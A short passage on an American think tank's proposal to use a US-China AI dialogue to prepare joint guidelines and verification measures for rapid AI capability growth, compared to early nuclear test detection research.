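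IFP, an American think tank, proposes preparing for a larger agreement without assuming that either obstacle will disappear. Its plan would use the AI Dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to develop verification measures, so that they would be ready if a future government wanted such an agreement. Scientists could begin that work while Trump and Xi still disagreed about a cap, much as scientists began studying how to detect nuclear tests five years before the 1963 treaty.
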